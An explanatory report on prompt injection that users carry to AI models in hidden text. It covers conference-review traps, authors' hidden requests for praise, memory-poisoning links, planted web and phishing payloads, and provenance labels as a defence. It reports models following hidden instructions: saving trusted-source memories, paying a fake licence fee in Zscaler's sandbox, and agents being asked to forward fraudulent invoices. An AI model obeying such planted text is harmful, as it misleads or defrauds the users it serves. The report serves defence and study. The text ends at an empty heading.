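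The permissive column also suggests that many payloads reached a model without showing up in the reviews. Very few reviews under the permissive policy contained the phrases, but 66.5% of all surveyed reviewers who had used a model had used it to understand the paper, which usually means giving it at least part of the text. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a proof and then writes the review without its help has still exposed the model to the payload, and ICML had no way to detect this. An attacker targeting an agent that can send email would not need the user to copy its output anywhere.

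### How far the result applies to agents

A rate of about 2% is much closer to one in a hundred than to one in a hundred thousand, but applying it to website visitors would be a mistake. ICML required reviewers to write about the papers it assigned them, so they had an unusually strong reason to give the text to a model. Someone who reads a lentil soup recipe may cook the soup without giving the text to a model.

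In some respects, ICML's reviewers should have been harder to catch than most people. Those under the conservative policy had promised not to use AI and risked having their own papers rejected if they did. They were also machine learning researchers, many of whom had presumably heard of prompt injection and could have read about this particular test. Still, 506 of them submitted reviews containing the hidden phrases, which suggests that general warnings are a weak defence against hidden text that users carry into AI tools.

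Models may not comply as often with real attacks, because adding two ordinary phrases to a review is harmless. Some of the agents that Schmotz and colleagues tested seldom carried out plainly harmful instructions in skill files. The models at ICML also mostly wrote text rather than taking actions. A payload that asks for a file or a payment works only if the model does not refuse the request and its tools allow the action.

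The test also provides no evidence about stored payloads. At ICML, the delay came before a model read the PDF, and the effect appeared in the model's answer. No one measured whether a model kept the instruction in memory or followed it in a later session.

### NeurIPS and the objections to hidden prompts

Another large machine learning conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions in papers in 2026. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) prohibited reviewers from sharing submissions with language models the conference had not approved, and prohibited authors from attempting prompt injection. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reported that the organisers then inserted prompts to catch reviewers who broke the rule.

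One of those reviewers was Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and doing so made some of the hidden text visible. Auer assumed that the authors had put it there and initially rejected the first paper he was reviewing. He withdrew his objection after he found hidden prompts in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them online. The statistical guarantee protects reviewers from being falsely accused of using AI, but it doesn't protect authors from reviewers who wrongly accuse them of cheating. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, which helps only if the reviewer contacts the committee.

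Auer also objected on principle, arguing that the trap damages the trust that reviewing depends on because it amounts to "treating your reviewers as suspects". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who co-developed the method and led ICML's effort, replied that researchers had shown overwhelming support and were tired of reviews copied from a model.

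Atito said she found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply, because it depends on choosing phrases at random for each paper. A human reviewer could easily write the example phrases that The Transmitter published. NeurIPS may have varied the phrases or added other safeguards, but the committee declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the prompts less effective.

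Several people in the ICML survey praised the hidden phrases but considered the method "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. The test works only while models follow instructions hidden in documents, a weakness that AI companies are trying to remove. If a future conference catches fewer reviewers, it will be hard to know whether reviewers have become more honest, have become better at hiding their use of AI, or are using safer models.

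### Authors who ask for praise

Some authors have hidden instructions in their own papers asking AI tools for good reviews. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) found such prompts in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review), whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counted 18 such manuscripts, with prompts ranging from a short request for a positive review to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

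The idea seems to have come from people warning about the problem. In *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traced it to a social media post and a research paper from late 2024, both written to investigate and expose the weakness.

Lin rejects the defence that authors hid the prompts only to catch reviewers who used AI, because the prompts consistently served the authors' own interests. ICML's test shows that a harmless phrase is enough to catch such reviewers, whereas a request for praise benefits the author even if nobody checks for AI use.

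Counting these prompts in public papers probably misses many of them, because an author can remove the text before publication. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) described a preprint with a hidden prompt inside a figure. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University who investigates problems in published research, found it while searching for such prompts. The journal's version did not contain the prompt. But Retraction Watch also reported a hidden prompt in a paper that a biomedical engineering journal had published. The publisher has retracted that paper.

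It is unclear whether any of these prompts improved a paper's chances. ICML's figures give a rough idea of how often such a prompt might reach a model and affect a review. Main-track papers received about four reviews each, and about 2% of reviews contained the hidden phrases. If those reviews were spread evenly, about 8% of papers would have had at least one such review.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025) reports that simple hidden prompts raised acceptance rates to as much as 100%. But many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so the prompts could change little there. An author might gain more from a reviewer using one of those models than from the hidden text.

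### Hidden text in classroom assignments

Teachers have used the same technique on students and found many more cases. The historian Will Teague writes in HuffPost that he hid text in the directions for an assignment on a book about a planned rebellion of enslaved people in 1800. The text would lead a model to write from a Marxist perspective, and 33 of the 122 papers he received (27%) took that perspective. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that he then sent all his classes the totals, without revealing whom he had caught, and gave students 48 hours to own up, which many did.

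Jason Gibson of Alcorn State University in Mississippi reportedly caught 32 of 35 students using AI to cheat on a midterm because their answers included an irrelevant word that he had requested in hidden text. OECD's *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of the case, so its details are less certain than Teague's.

These cases suggest that when people have a routine writing task and a model that can do it for them, they can carry hidden text into the model at a far higher rate than at ICML. They do not establish a typical rate, because each involves a single teacher, and a teacher who catches almost nobody is less likely to appear in the news. Neither account describes a safeguard like ICML's random draw. A student might plausibly choose a Marxist reading of a slave rebellion on their own, although Teague thought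 the signs were unmistakable. A student who uses a screen reader might also hear the hidden text and follow it in good faith.

*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) presents a tool that lets teachers add hidden text to assignments. The paper advises teachers to tell students about the policy in advance, because this is ethically required and because an announced policy probably deters more cheating than any single trap detects.

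The researchers also checked whether the hidden text would survive the programs a student might receive an assignment through. It survived in all the word processors, email, workplace chat programs and course websites they tried. Some social networks and some phone versions of a note-taking app removed it. An attacker's hidden text could survive the same programs, including the plain-text email that coworkers forward to one another.

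## Attacks observed in real email and on real websites

Unlike the organisers of ICML, who knew which instructions they had hidden and where, companies that protect email and websites have to search for instructions that other people have hidden. Finding one proves that someone planted it, but not that a person carried it to an agent or that an agent acted on it.

Six companies published findings of this kind in 2026. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email, and Google searched an archive of web pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describe malicious websites. Barracuda and Sublime Security, which sell email protection, each analysed a phishing campaign in October. The table shows how far each company's findings support the three claims.

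| Company | Where and when it looked | Payloads planted | People carried them | Agents in use obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Links in email over 60 days | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Possible, but no count of clicks | No case documented |
| Google | Archived web pages, November 2025 to February 2026 | No total; malicious cases rose 32% | Not examined | Not examined |
| Unit 42 | Its own web monitoring, no period stated | 12 cases described, no total | Not examined | None confirmed |
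| Zscaler | Websites, no method or period stated | 2 campaigns, 11 web addresses | Not examined | Only in its own tests |
| Barracuda | Email, no period stated | 1 campaign, no size stated | Not examined | None reported |
| Sublime Security | Email, 22 October 2026 | 1 campaign, no size stated | Not examined | None reported |

### Links with a prefilled prompt

Some websites have a button for summarising the page with AI, which links to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The link's address contains a prompt that the assistant's page puts into the user's message box. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were adding instructions to these prompts telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

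This is the closest attack to what happened to Ines that defenders have found in use. The link is the carrier, and the user's click brings the payload to the agent. The user gets the summary they wanted and has no reason to think about the button again. If the assistant has saved the preference, the trigger may be a question the user asks weeks later about which product to buy.

The payload arrives in the user's own message, as it did with Ines's recipe, so an assistant that stores only what the user wrote would still store it. The request also looks normal, because users do ask assistants to remember things.

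A user can see the prompt by holding the pointer over the button and reading the full address, though few people read long web addresses. According to Microsoft, the assistant acts on the prompt as soon as the link opens, before the user can object. If the assistant displayed the whole prompt and waited for the user to press send, the user could delete the second request.

All 31 companies behind the prompts were legitimate businesses. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. Some ran food and recipe sites, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made code package and website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. A company can therefore use the technique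 without knowing about prompt injection, and some of the 31 may not have thought of it as an attack.

The figure of 50 counts different prompts, each of which could have appeared in one email or a million. It comes only from email, but the buttons are mainly on websites, so it probably leaves out many prompts that people encountered while browsing.

Microsoft published searches that its business customers can run on their own records, and one of them lists the users who clicked on a link that passes a hidden prompt to an AI assistant. The search works for organisations that use Microsoft's link-checking service, and a similar one would work on browser histories or a company's web traffic logs. Microsoft could have reported the number of clicks but did not. That number would overstate successful attacks, since an assistant can receive a prompt and save nothing.

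Microsoft demonstrated the attack on one assistant, using a link for a made-up website. After the click, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. It did not document any real user whose assistant's memory had been altered, or any recommendation that changed as a result. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice, are hypothetical.

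The missing evidence about storage matters more because Pulipaka and colleagues found in laboratory tests that a false memory about the user often affected later requests on the same subject. If assistants save even a modest share of these prompts, some users are probably already getting biased recommendations. Users could read their saved memories and delete any that praise a company they don't recognise. But if they do recognise the company, they may not remember whether they asked the assistant to trust it.

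Microsoft classifies the attack under prompt injection and memory poisoning in MITRE's ATLAS, and under "malicious link" in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. The ATT&CK entry covers the user's click, which the ATLAS entries leave out.

### Planted text on web pages

Google made the broadest search, using Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Software first searched for phrases common in prompt injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

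The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were harmless text from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. A simple count of suspicious phrases would mostly have measured how much people write about the subject.

Most of the real injections were pranks, self-promotion, requests about how an assistant should summarise the page, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site was set up to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number of injections were meant to steal data, and the example Google published was the site owner's own experiment. Other sites contained commands to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods security researchers had published in 2025.

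Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more capable and attackers can now automate their work. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, and searching for familiar phrases will miss injections with unusual wording.

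Unit 42 sounds more alarmed, writing that attackers have "actively weaponized" the technique, but the most common aim it found, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. Destroying data accounted for 14.2% of the aims, and getting harmful content past an AI moderator for 9.5%. Unit 42 did not publish the total needed to convert these percentages into numbers of pages.

The two companies disagree partly because they label what they found differently. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which payloads succeed. A hidden command to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no agent with access to a database ever visits the page. Google saw similar commands and thought most came from people running experiments or playing pranks.

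One of Unit 42's cases looks like serious crime. In December 2025 it reported a scam page for "military" glasses, with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 separate hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it, so whoever made it was presumably trying to make the attack work. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad-checking system in real use.

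These pages are also weak evidence about carried attacks, because an ad-checking system fetches a page without a user's help. Many of the payloads were in parts of a page that a visitor doesn't normally copy, such as its metadata or the attributes in its code. Copying a paragraph into a chat would leave these payloads behind, but giving an agent the page's address could expose the agent to all of them.

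### Payments in a test and losses in a summary

By early July 2026, the cloud security company Zscaler had found two fraud campaigns. The first used a website posing as documentation for a piece of Python software. Hidden text told coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and human visitors saw the same offer. The person behind it had ten GitHub projects that linked to similar sites. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the fake site as the genuine one.

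Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, then ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid for the licence key: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama.

In the DeBank test, no model accepted the false site when it also had the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted the false site when it had other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had only the false page. A user who gives an agent a single document to work from puts it in roughly the position where Sonnet failed.

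Zscaler obtained these results in a laboratory with payloads from real websites, though it describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The real payloads make the tests more realistic than ones with payloads that researchers wrote, but Zscaler gave its agent no spending limit, which favours the attacker. A limit might not have mattered much here. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small sums to stay within an agent's limit and avoid setting off a fraud alert.

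The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than the price on the website, so Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks. No evidence connects them to an AI agent.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that attackers caused agents to make unauthorised payments, causing financial losses. The text is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, and it misreports planted payloads and simulated payments as theft. Anyone using the database to count incidents would include this one.

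The companies' findings overlap, so adding them up would not give an accurate total. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a website that tried to make agents buy running shoes, and Google may have counted some of the same pages.

### Hidden instructions in phishing email

Most of the hidden text that defenders find in phishing emails is meant for the security software that screens those emails. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with hidden text telling a language model to classify the message as harmless. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reports that attacks on security tools made up almost all of the prompt injection that Sublime was seeing in use.

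Some hidden text contains no instructions. In one phishing email, the attacker hid a passage from an unrelated newsletter, probably, Sublime Security thinks, to make the message look ordinary to an AI filter. Sublime also calls this prompt injection, but it doesn't fit the usual definition because the text doesn't tell the model to do anything. Counting such text as an attack on agents can inflate the total, as can counting the invisible characters that Microsoft found in loan-themed phishing.

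Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for attacks that try to make an agent do something and "indirect" for those that try to mislead a security filter. In the more common usage both are indirect, so Sublime's terms can confuse readers who compare reports.

A Sublime researcher told IT Brew in May that the company had found a few dozen different examples of the padding tactic in a week, but said, "We did not see it work." That remark is more credible because it doesn't help Sublime sell its product.

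In October, both email companies described attacks on assistants that read a person's inbox. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that Barracuda's example looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam rating. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. If the recipient ignored it, the hidden text could make an assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent in its summary. Barracuda also gave the example of an invoice email whose hidden text told an assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how many such emails it had found or whether any assistant had followed the hidden instructions.

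*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes more fully the campaign that Sublime observed on 22 October. The emails contained false invoices for about $88,000 from a cybersecurity company and appeared to come from the founder or chief executive of the recipient's organisation. Most went to financial controllers. The emails included an invented earlier conversation and a discount that was about to expire. They also contained an invisible instruction for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to what looked like the organisation's accounts-payable address.

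This was a modest request, and agents that handle invoices may forward them many times a day. If an agent had complied, the accounts department could have received the invoice from the controller's mailbox, with no sign that the controller hadn't sent it. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent does not describe any model forwarding the invoice, either in these tests or at a target organisation.

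The user does not have to carry the payload in either campaign, because the assistant already has access to the inbox. Both attacks instead rely on a person at the end, who opens the attachment or pays the invoice after the agent passes on the attacker's message.

### Why defenders mostly see planted text

Email filters and web crawlers can find planted payloads because filters examine messages before they arrive and crawlers read pages whether or not anyone visits them. Neither is involved when a user copies text into an assistant. The website may not record the copying, and the assistant's provider receives only a message from its own customer. Clicking a link leaves a web address in a log, so Microsoft can offer a search for clicks but has nothing comparable for pasted text.

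The trigger is even harder to observe, because the request looks as ordinary as Ines's grocery order. An investigator would have to connect the request to the stored preference and to the click that created it, but different companies may hold those records, or the records may not exist.

The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that there are none, because a biased recommendation or a forwarded invoice can look like normal work and the victim may not notice anything wrong. But failed attacks also leave little trace, and the large amount of planted text does not prove that any of it is succeeding.

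The companies' commercial interests also affect what they publish. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Barracuda and Sublime all sell products that detect these attacks, so reporting a new kind of threat is good publicity for them and reporting a small total is not. This is a reason to doubt their language more than their examples. Unit 42 and Zscaler both listed the websites they had found, so other researchers could check that the payloads existed, but nobody outside the companies can check how many customers encountered them.

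Assistant providers could fill part of the gap by counting the saved memories that match known promotional prompts, if they could do so without exposing users' private information. Organisations could also test whether their agents obey injected instructions. Trent recommends sending emails with known injections to a test mailbox and checking that its agent doesn't forward anything. To measure how often users carry instructions into their assistants, an organisation could add a summary button to its internal website that opens a prefilled prompt asking the assistant to save a harmless preference. It could then compare the number of employees who clicked with the number whose assistants saved the preference.

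## Source labels on clipboards, files and email

When Ines copied the recipe into her document on Monday, the name of the recipe site was lost, but her computer had probably stored it briefly. Several browsers attach a page's address to text that a user copies from it. Windows and macOS mark many downloaded files as coming from the internet, and mail servers check which domain sent a message. Engineers designed these labels for other purposes, mainly to stop people from running malicious programs. An agent could also use them to tell a stranger's words from its user's, but only if the labels are still attached when the text reaches it.

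### The Mark of the Web

In 2003 Microsoft gave Windows a label for files from the internet, known as the Mark of the Web. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security product Defender, explains it on his blog, text/plain (2016, last updated May 2024). When a browser saves a download, it also writes a short record named Zone.Identifier. Windows stores this record alongside the file's contents, so a person who opens the file doesn't see it.

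The main entry is a number for a security zone. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists the values as 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the local intranet, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. If a file comes from a trusted site but the user reached it through a link on an ordinary web page, Windows records the internet zone.

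At first the record left out the file's web address to protect privacy. A similar mark inside saved web pages did include the address, and attackers used Google to find marks that contained usernames and passwords. Microsoft later decided the benefits outweighed this risk, and since Windows 10 the record has included the addresses of the file and the page that linked to it. An agent that read the record could therefore learn which site the file came from.

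When a user tries to run a marked program, Windows checks its reputation and digital signature, has antivirus software scan it and asks the user to confirm. Office opens marked documents in Protected View, a restricted mode, and since 2022 it has blocked macros (small programs inside documents) in files from the internet. Windows Explorer stopped previewing many marked files after the October 2025 updates, according to text/plain's *Windows Shell Previews*.

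These precautions guard against harmful code, but a payload for an agent can be plain text. *Mark-of-the-Web* (text/plain, 2024) explains that Windows opens most types of downloaded file without a warning and prompts only for those classified as high-risk. A readme or a CV would normally open without a prompt. Protected View does not remove hidden sentences from a document, so an agent reading the document would still receive them.

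### How files lose the mark

Lawrence calls the mark "valuable, but fragile". The table lists ordinary operations that, according to text/plain and Microsoft, can remove it or prevent a program from adding it.

| Operation | What happens to the mark |
|---|---|
| Dragging an attachment out of Outlook | Outlook 2010 added no mark, though it did when the user chose "Save As" |
| Downloading with a command-line tool such as curl | The tool adds no mark |
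| Receiving a file through OneDrive's sync program | The program adds no mark |
| Copying a file to a USB drive with the FAT32 format | The copy has no mark |
| Extracting a file from an archive | Windows Explorer passes the mark on; in 7-Zip 22.0 this is optional |
| Clicking "Unblock" in the file's properties | Windows removes the mark |
| Running a downloaded program on Windows 11 | Windows removes the mark after checking the program's reputation |

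The OneDrive case matters in offices, where colleagues often pass files through shared folders. If one person downloads a document and puts it in a synced folder, everyone else's copy arrives unmarked. Coding agents often download projects with command-line tools, so they would probably find no mark on a project's readme either.

The mark is also attached to the file rather than its text, so if a user copies a paragraph from a marked document into a new one, Windows treats the new document as the user's own work.

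### The macOS quarantine attribute

Apple added a comparable label to macOS in 2007, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine and the quarantine flag* (2020). This quarantine attribute is a short record that macOS stores outside the file's contents. An example in 0xmachos's *Quarantine Intro* (2019) contains status flags, the time of the download, the name of the program that downloaded the file (Safari) and an identifier. The web address goes in a separate attribute. According to Mozilla's *Downloads*, Firefox writes both attributes on a Mac and also records the address on Windows and Linux, but writes nothing for downloads from a private window.

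On macOS, as on Windows, whether a file gets a label depends on the program that saves it. Most programs that download files opt in, and macOS overrides the settings of some that don't. The command-line tool curl doesn't label its downloads on either system, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Who decides to quarantine files?* (2025) notes that malicious software almost always uses curl to avoid quarantine.

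macOS has explicit rules about when to keep the attribute. The Eclectic Light Company's *The secret life of the xattr* (2026) lists them from Apple's published code. The quarantine attribute survives when a user copies, syncs or backs up a file. Under the same rules, it does not survive when a program saves a changed version or when the user shares the file, for example as an email attachment. The web address survives saving but not sharing. Removing it from shared files protects the sender's privacy, but it also means that the recipient's agent cannot learn which site the file came from. The recipient's email program may add a new quarantine attribute, which would record that program and not the original website.

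### Labels on copied text

A clipboard can hold the same passage in several formats at once, such as plain text and HTML, and the program that receives the paste chooses which to read. Browsers can add a format that records where the passage came from. In *Attack Techniques*, on the blog text/plain, Lawrence traces the idea to a 2011 update of Internet Explorer 9, which added a format called msSourceUrl for the page's address. Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome and Edge, has a similar format named "Chromium internal source URL", which Lawrence understands was originally meant to help companies stop confidential data from leaking. Firefox's version is text/x-moz-url-priv. When a user drags text or a link instead of copying it, Chromium records the site it came from, but not the full page address, in a format called chromium/x-renderer-taint.

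The HTML format can also include a SourceURL field. Microsoft's note-taking program OneNote used it to add a line beginning "Pasted from" when a user pasted text from a web page, as Microsoft's *How can I get the URL to the Web page* (2014) explains. The article warns that a carelessly written program could mistake text on the page for this field, which would let a website misstate its address.

Each browser uses a different name for its label, so a program has to look for all of them. Goulikar (2025) proposed a common format in November to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Security programs on several platforms already used the existing labels to check whether copied text had come from a known malicious site. Firefox's representatives supported the idea of a common format at a W3C meeting, but nobody present knew what Apple's Safari browser did (Wilm, 2025).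 The group still had no draft in February 2026 (Wilm, 2026).

van Kesteren (2025) objected that users would not want the receiving program to know which website they had been on. This concern would be greater with an AI assistant, because the address could go to the company that runs it along with the text. Someone who pasted a passage about a disease might reveal which clinic's site they had been reading. tanu18 (2025) replied that browsers already put this information on the clipboard and that web pages would not be able to read the standard label. Only programs running directly on the computer, such as security tools, would have access.

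That restriction protects privacy, but it would also prevent an assistant that runs as a web page, as ChatGPT does for many users, from reading the label. A desktop assistant or a browser with a built-in agent, such as Atlas, could read it. These accounts of clipboard labels mention security programs and OneNote reading them, but no AI assistants.

Even an assistant that read the label would learn only where the user had last copied the text. On Monday, Ines's clipboard would have held the recipe site's address, but on Thursday she copied the recipe from her own document. If she kept the document in a web-based editor, the label would give the editor's address, and if she used a desktop program, there might be no label. A clipboard label would have been more useful against Samoilenko's copy-and-paste attack, in which the user copied text from the attacker's page and pasted it straight into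 ChatGPT.

### Pasted commands and the warnings against them

Lawrence became interested in clipboard labels because of a scam that also relies on a person to carry the payload. A malicious website puts a command on a visitor's clipboard without telling them, then persuades them to paste it into a part of the operating system that runs commands. Lawrence calls this a trojaned clipboard, and security companies usually call it ClickFix. In *Vibe-coding for security* (text/plain, 2025), he writes that the attacker gets the user to "carry their attack payload across a security boundary". Victims of this scam at least know they are following instructions from a website, whereas Ines didn't know her recipe contained any.

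Software makers have added safeguards where such pastes do the most damage. Over a decade ago, attackers persuaded Facebook users to paste code into the browser's address bar, so browsers began removing the prefix that made it run. Chromium and Firefox now block pasting into their developer consoles by default. Microsoft's Windows Terminal warns users if pasted text contains a line break, which could make a command run immediately.

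Apple added a warning to the Mac's Terminal in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* explains that the warning appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command copied from a source such as a website, a chat agent or an email app. Including chat agents makes sense because an assistant that has read a payload could pass a harmful command on to its user.

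The source label behind this warning is the program the text was copied from, not the web address. Adam Codega, quoted in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), found that Terminal checks that program against a list of 74 and ignores what the text contains, so even a harmless greeting can trigger the warning. Terminal therefore treats a command copied in Safari the same way whether it came from Apple's own support site or a scam page.

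Apple also has a more detailed record of each paste. In *No Paste for You!*, Wardle (2026) examined macOS 26.4 with its protections turned off and found an event that includes the source program, the destination program and the pasted text. The event lets Apple's malware protection approve or block the paste. Apple does not give other companies' security tools access to it, so they could not use it to protect an agent.

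Lawrence doubted that more warnings would help. He wrote that "99.99% of the time, nothing bad is happening" when someone pastes text, so a warning would mostly annoy people. He meant this as a figure of speech, but his point also holds if the number is taken literally. With one hostile paste in 10,000, someone who pasted 20 passages a day would encounter one about every 500 days and have to dismiss 9,999 needless warnings in between.

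Apple reduced the number of warnings by exempting many experienced users. The warning doesn't appear if the user has opened Terminal in the past 30 days or has developer tools installed, according to Jeff Johnson, also quoted in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection*. These exemptions make the warning less annoying but leave gaps. The blogger Dr. Drang copied a command from Safari that downloaded and ran a file, and lost a test folder without seeing a warning.

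Lawrence used Google's Gemini to build ClipShield, a small experimental Windows program that combines several clues, and published the code. It watches the clipboard for text with Chromium's source label, searches that text for suspicious phrases and can pass it to antivirus software. It also warns users who open the Windows Run box, which runs commands, within 30 seconds of copying something. Copying from a website and opening the Run box are both normal, but doing one right after the other is much less common. Lawrence did not report how often ClipShield gave false alarms or missed an attack.

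### How an agent could use a label

Lawrence also described how any program could protect itself from copied text. It would look for the browsers' labels on the clipboard, pass the address to a Windows function called MapURLToZone to find its security zone, and ask the user for confirmation if necessary. An agent would not always have to interrupt the user, because its software could keep the labelled passage separate from the words the user typed and apply controls for untrusted text only to that passage. In Das and colleagues' tests, one defence stored only the user's messages in memory. With a working label, that defence could leave out the recipe and still store Ines's own request.

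The agent could also follow Rehberger's rule and ask for approval only when it is about to take a risky action and labelled text has already entered the conversation. This would produce far fewer warnings than asking at every paste.

The label would be a crude guide to whether text can be trusted, because most websites fall in the internet zone, including respectable news sites and the user's own webmail. The agent also couldn't assume that unlabelled text was safe, because many ordinary operations remove the label. A cautious agent would treat only typed words as the user's instructions, but then it would distrust a request the user had drafted in another program and pasted in.

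For files, text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) advises programs to use the same Windows function instead of reading the zone number themselves. A file's location can also make it untrusted, and a file inside a marked disk image inherits the image's mark even if it has none of its own. A Windows component that read the number directly failed to recognise some remote files as suspicious and suppressed a security prompt. Microsoft fixed the flaw in February 2024. If the function returns an error, the program should reject the file.

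A desktop agent could follow this advice when it opens a file on the user's computer. An assistant on a website normally can't, because a browser uploads a file's name and contents without the hidden Zone.Identifier record. The assistant's maker would need a desktop program, or help from the browser, to find out where the file came from.

### What sender authentication proves

Mail servers detect forged senders with three checks on the domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending domain adds a digital signature, which shows that nobody has since changed the signed parts of the message. SPF and DKIM can both pass for a domain that the reader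 never sees, so DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of them to pass for a domain that matches the one in the visible "From" line.

A message that passes all three checks was sent from, or signed by, the domain it appears to come from. The checks do not show who wrote it or whether its contents are honest. An attacker can pass them by registering a domain and setting them up there, or by sending email from a hacked account.

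When a person clicks "Forward", their email program normally creates a new message and copies the original text into it. The forwarder's domain then signs the whole message, including the original sender's words. The checks correctly pass because the forwarder did send the message. But the original signature is gone, and the lines that give the original sender and date are ordinary text that anyone could have typed.

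An agent that trusts mail from the user's colleagues would therefore trust a payload that a colleague forwarded. The invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed tried to exploit this kind of trust by telling the agent to forward the payload.

Forwarding an email as an attachment usually keeps its original headers and DKIM signature, which the recipient's software can check if the original domain still publishes the key. Automatic forwarding by a mail server also tends to keep the signature if the server doesn't alter the message, but SPF often fails because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list. In either case, the agent's software has to look for the original signature and show the model the result.

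Attached files can gain trust in the same way. Outlook marks attachments when a user saves them (Stevens, 2025, *Mark of the Web*), but Office has also treated attachments from inside and outside an organisation differently. Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* gives attachments from outside as an example of documents from the internet. In Outlook 2010 and 2013, a document from someone in the same organisation opened in Protected View only if an administrator had changed a setting (Microsoft, *Office document attachments open in Protected View in Outlook*). An employee who forwarded a supplier's document to a colleague could therefore remove the Protected View that had applied when the supplier sent it.

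### One recipe from web page to agent

Suppose Ines copies the lentil soup recipe in Chrome on a Windows computer and pastes it into a note. She later emails the text to her brother Rui, who forwards it to an address that his shopping agent reads. The table shows which labels remain after each step.

| Step | Label after the step | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Ines copies the recipe | Chromium's clipboard label | The recipe's web address |
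| She pastes it into a note | None, unless the program adds a line as OneNote did | Nothing, or the web address as ordinary text |
| She saves the note as a file | No Mark of the Web, because she created the file | Nothing |
| She emails the text to Rui | Sender authentication | Ines's email domain |
| Rui forwards it to his agent | Sender authentication for the new message | Rui's email domain |

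The agent receives valid proof that the message came from Rui's domain, but the message contains the pickle company's instruction. If Ines and Rui both use Gmail, the verified domain is the same in the last two rows and doesn't show that anyone else was involved. If Rui had copied the text from his webmail and pasted it into a desktop agent, the clipboard label would have shown the webmail site's address.

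OneNote's visible line is the only record in the table that could get from the note to the agent, because each program would carry it as part of the text. But Ines might delete it as clutter, and an attacker could write a similar line naming a respected cookery site. The clipboard label is harder for a web page to fake because the browser writes it, but it would reach the agent only if the note program stored it with the passage and the email program sent it on.

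## Source tracking inside an agent across sessions

Taint tracking means marking untrusted content and passing the mark to everything derived from it. Suppose the lentil soup recipe had reached Ines's agent with a label naming the recipe site. To stop the pickle order, the agent's software would have had to copy that label to the note about pickles, save it with the note, and check it eleven days later before placing the order.

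### The rule for derived content

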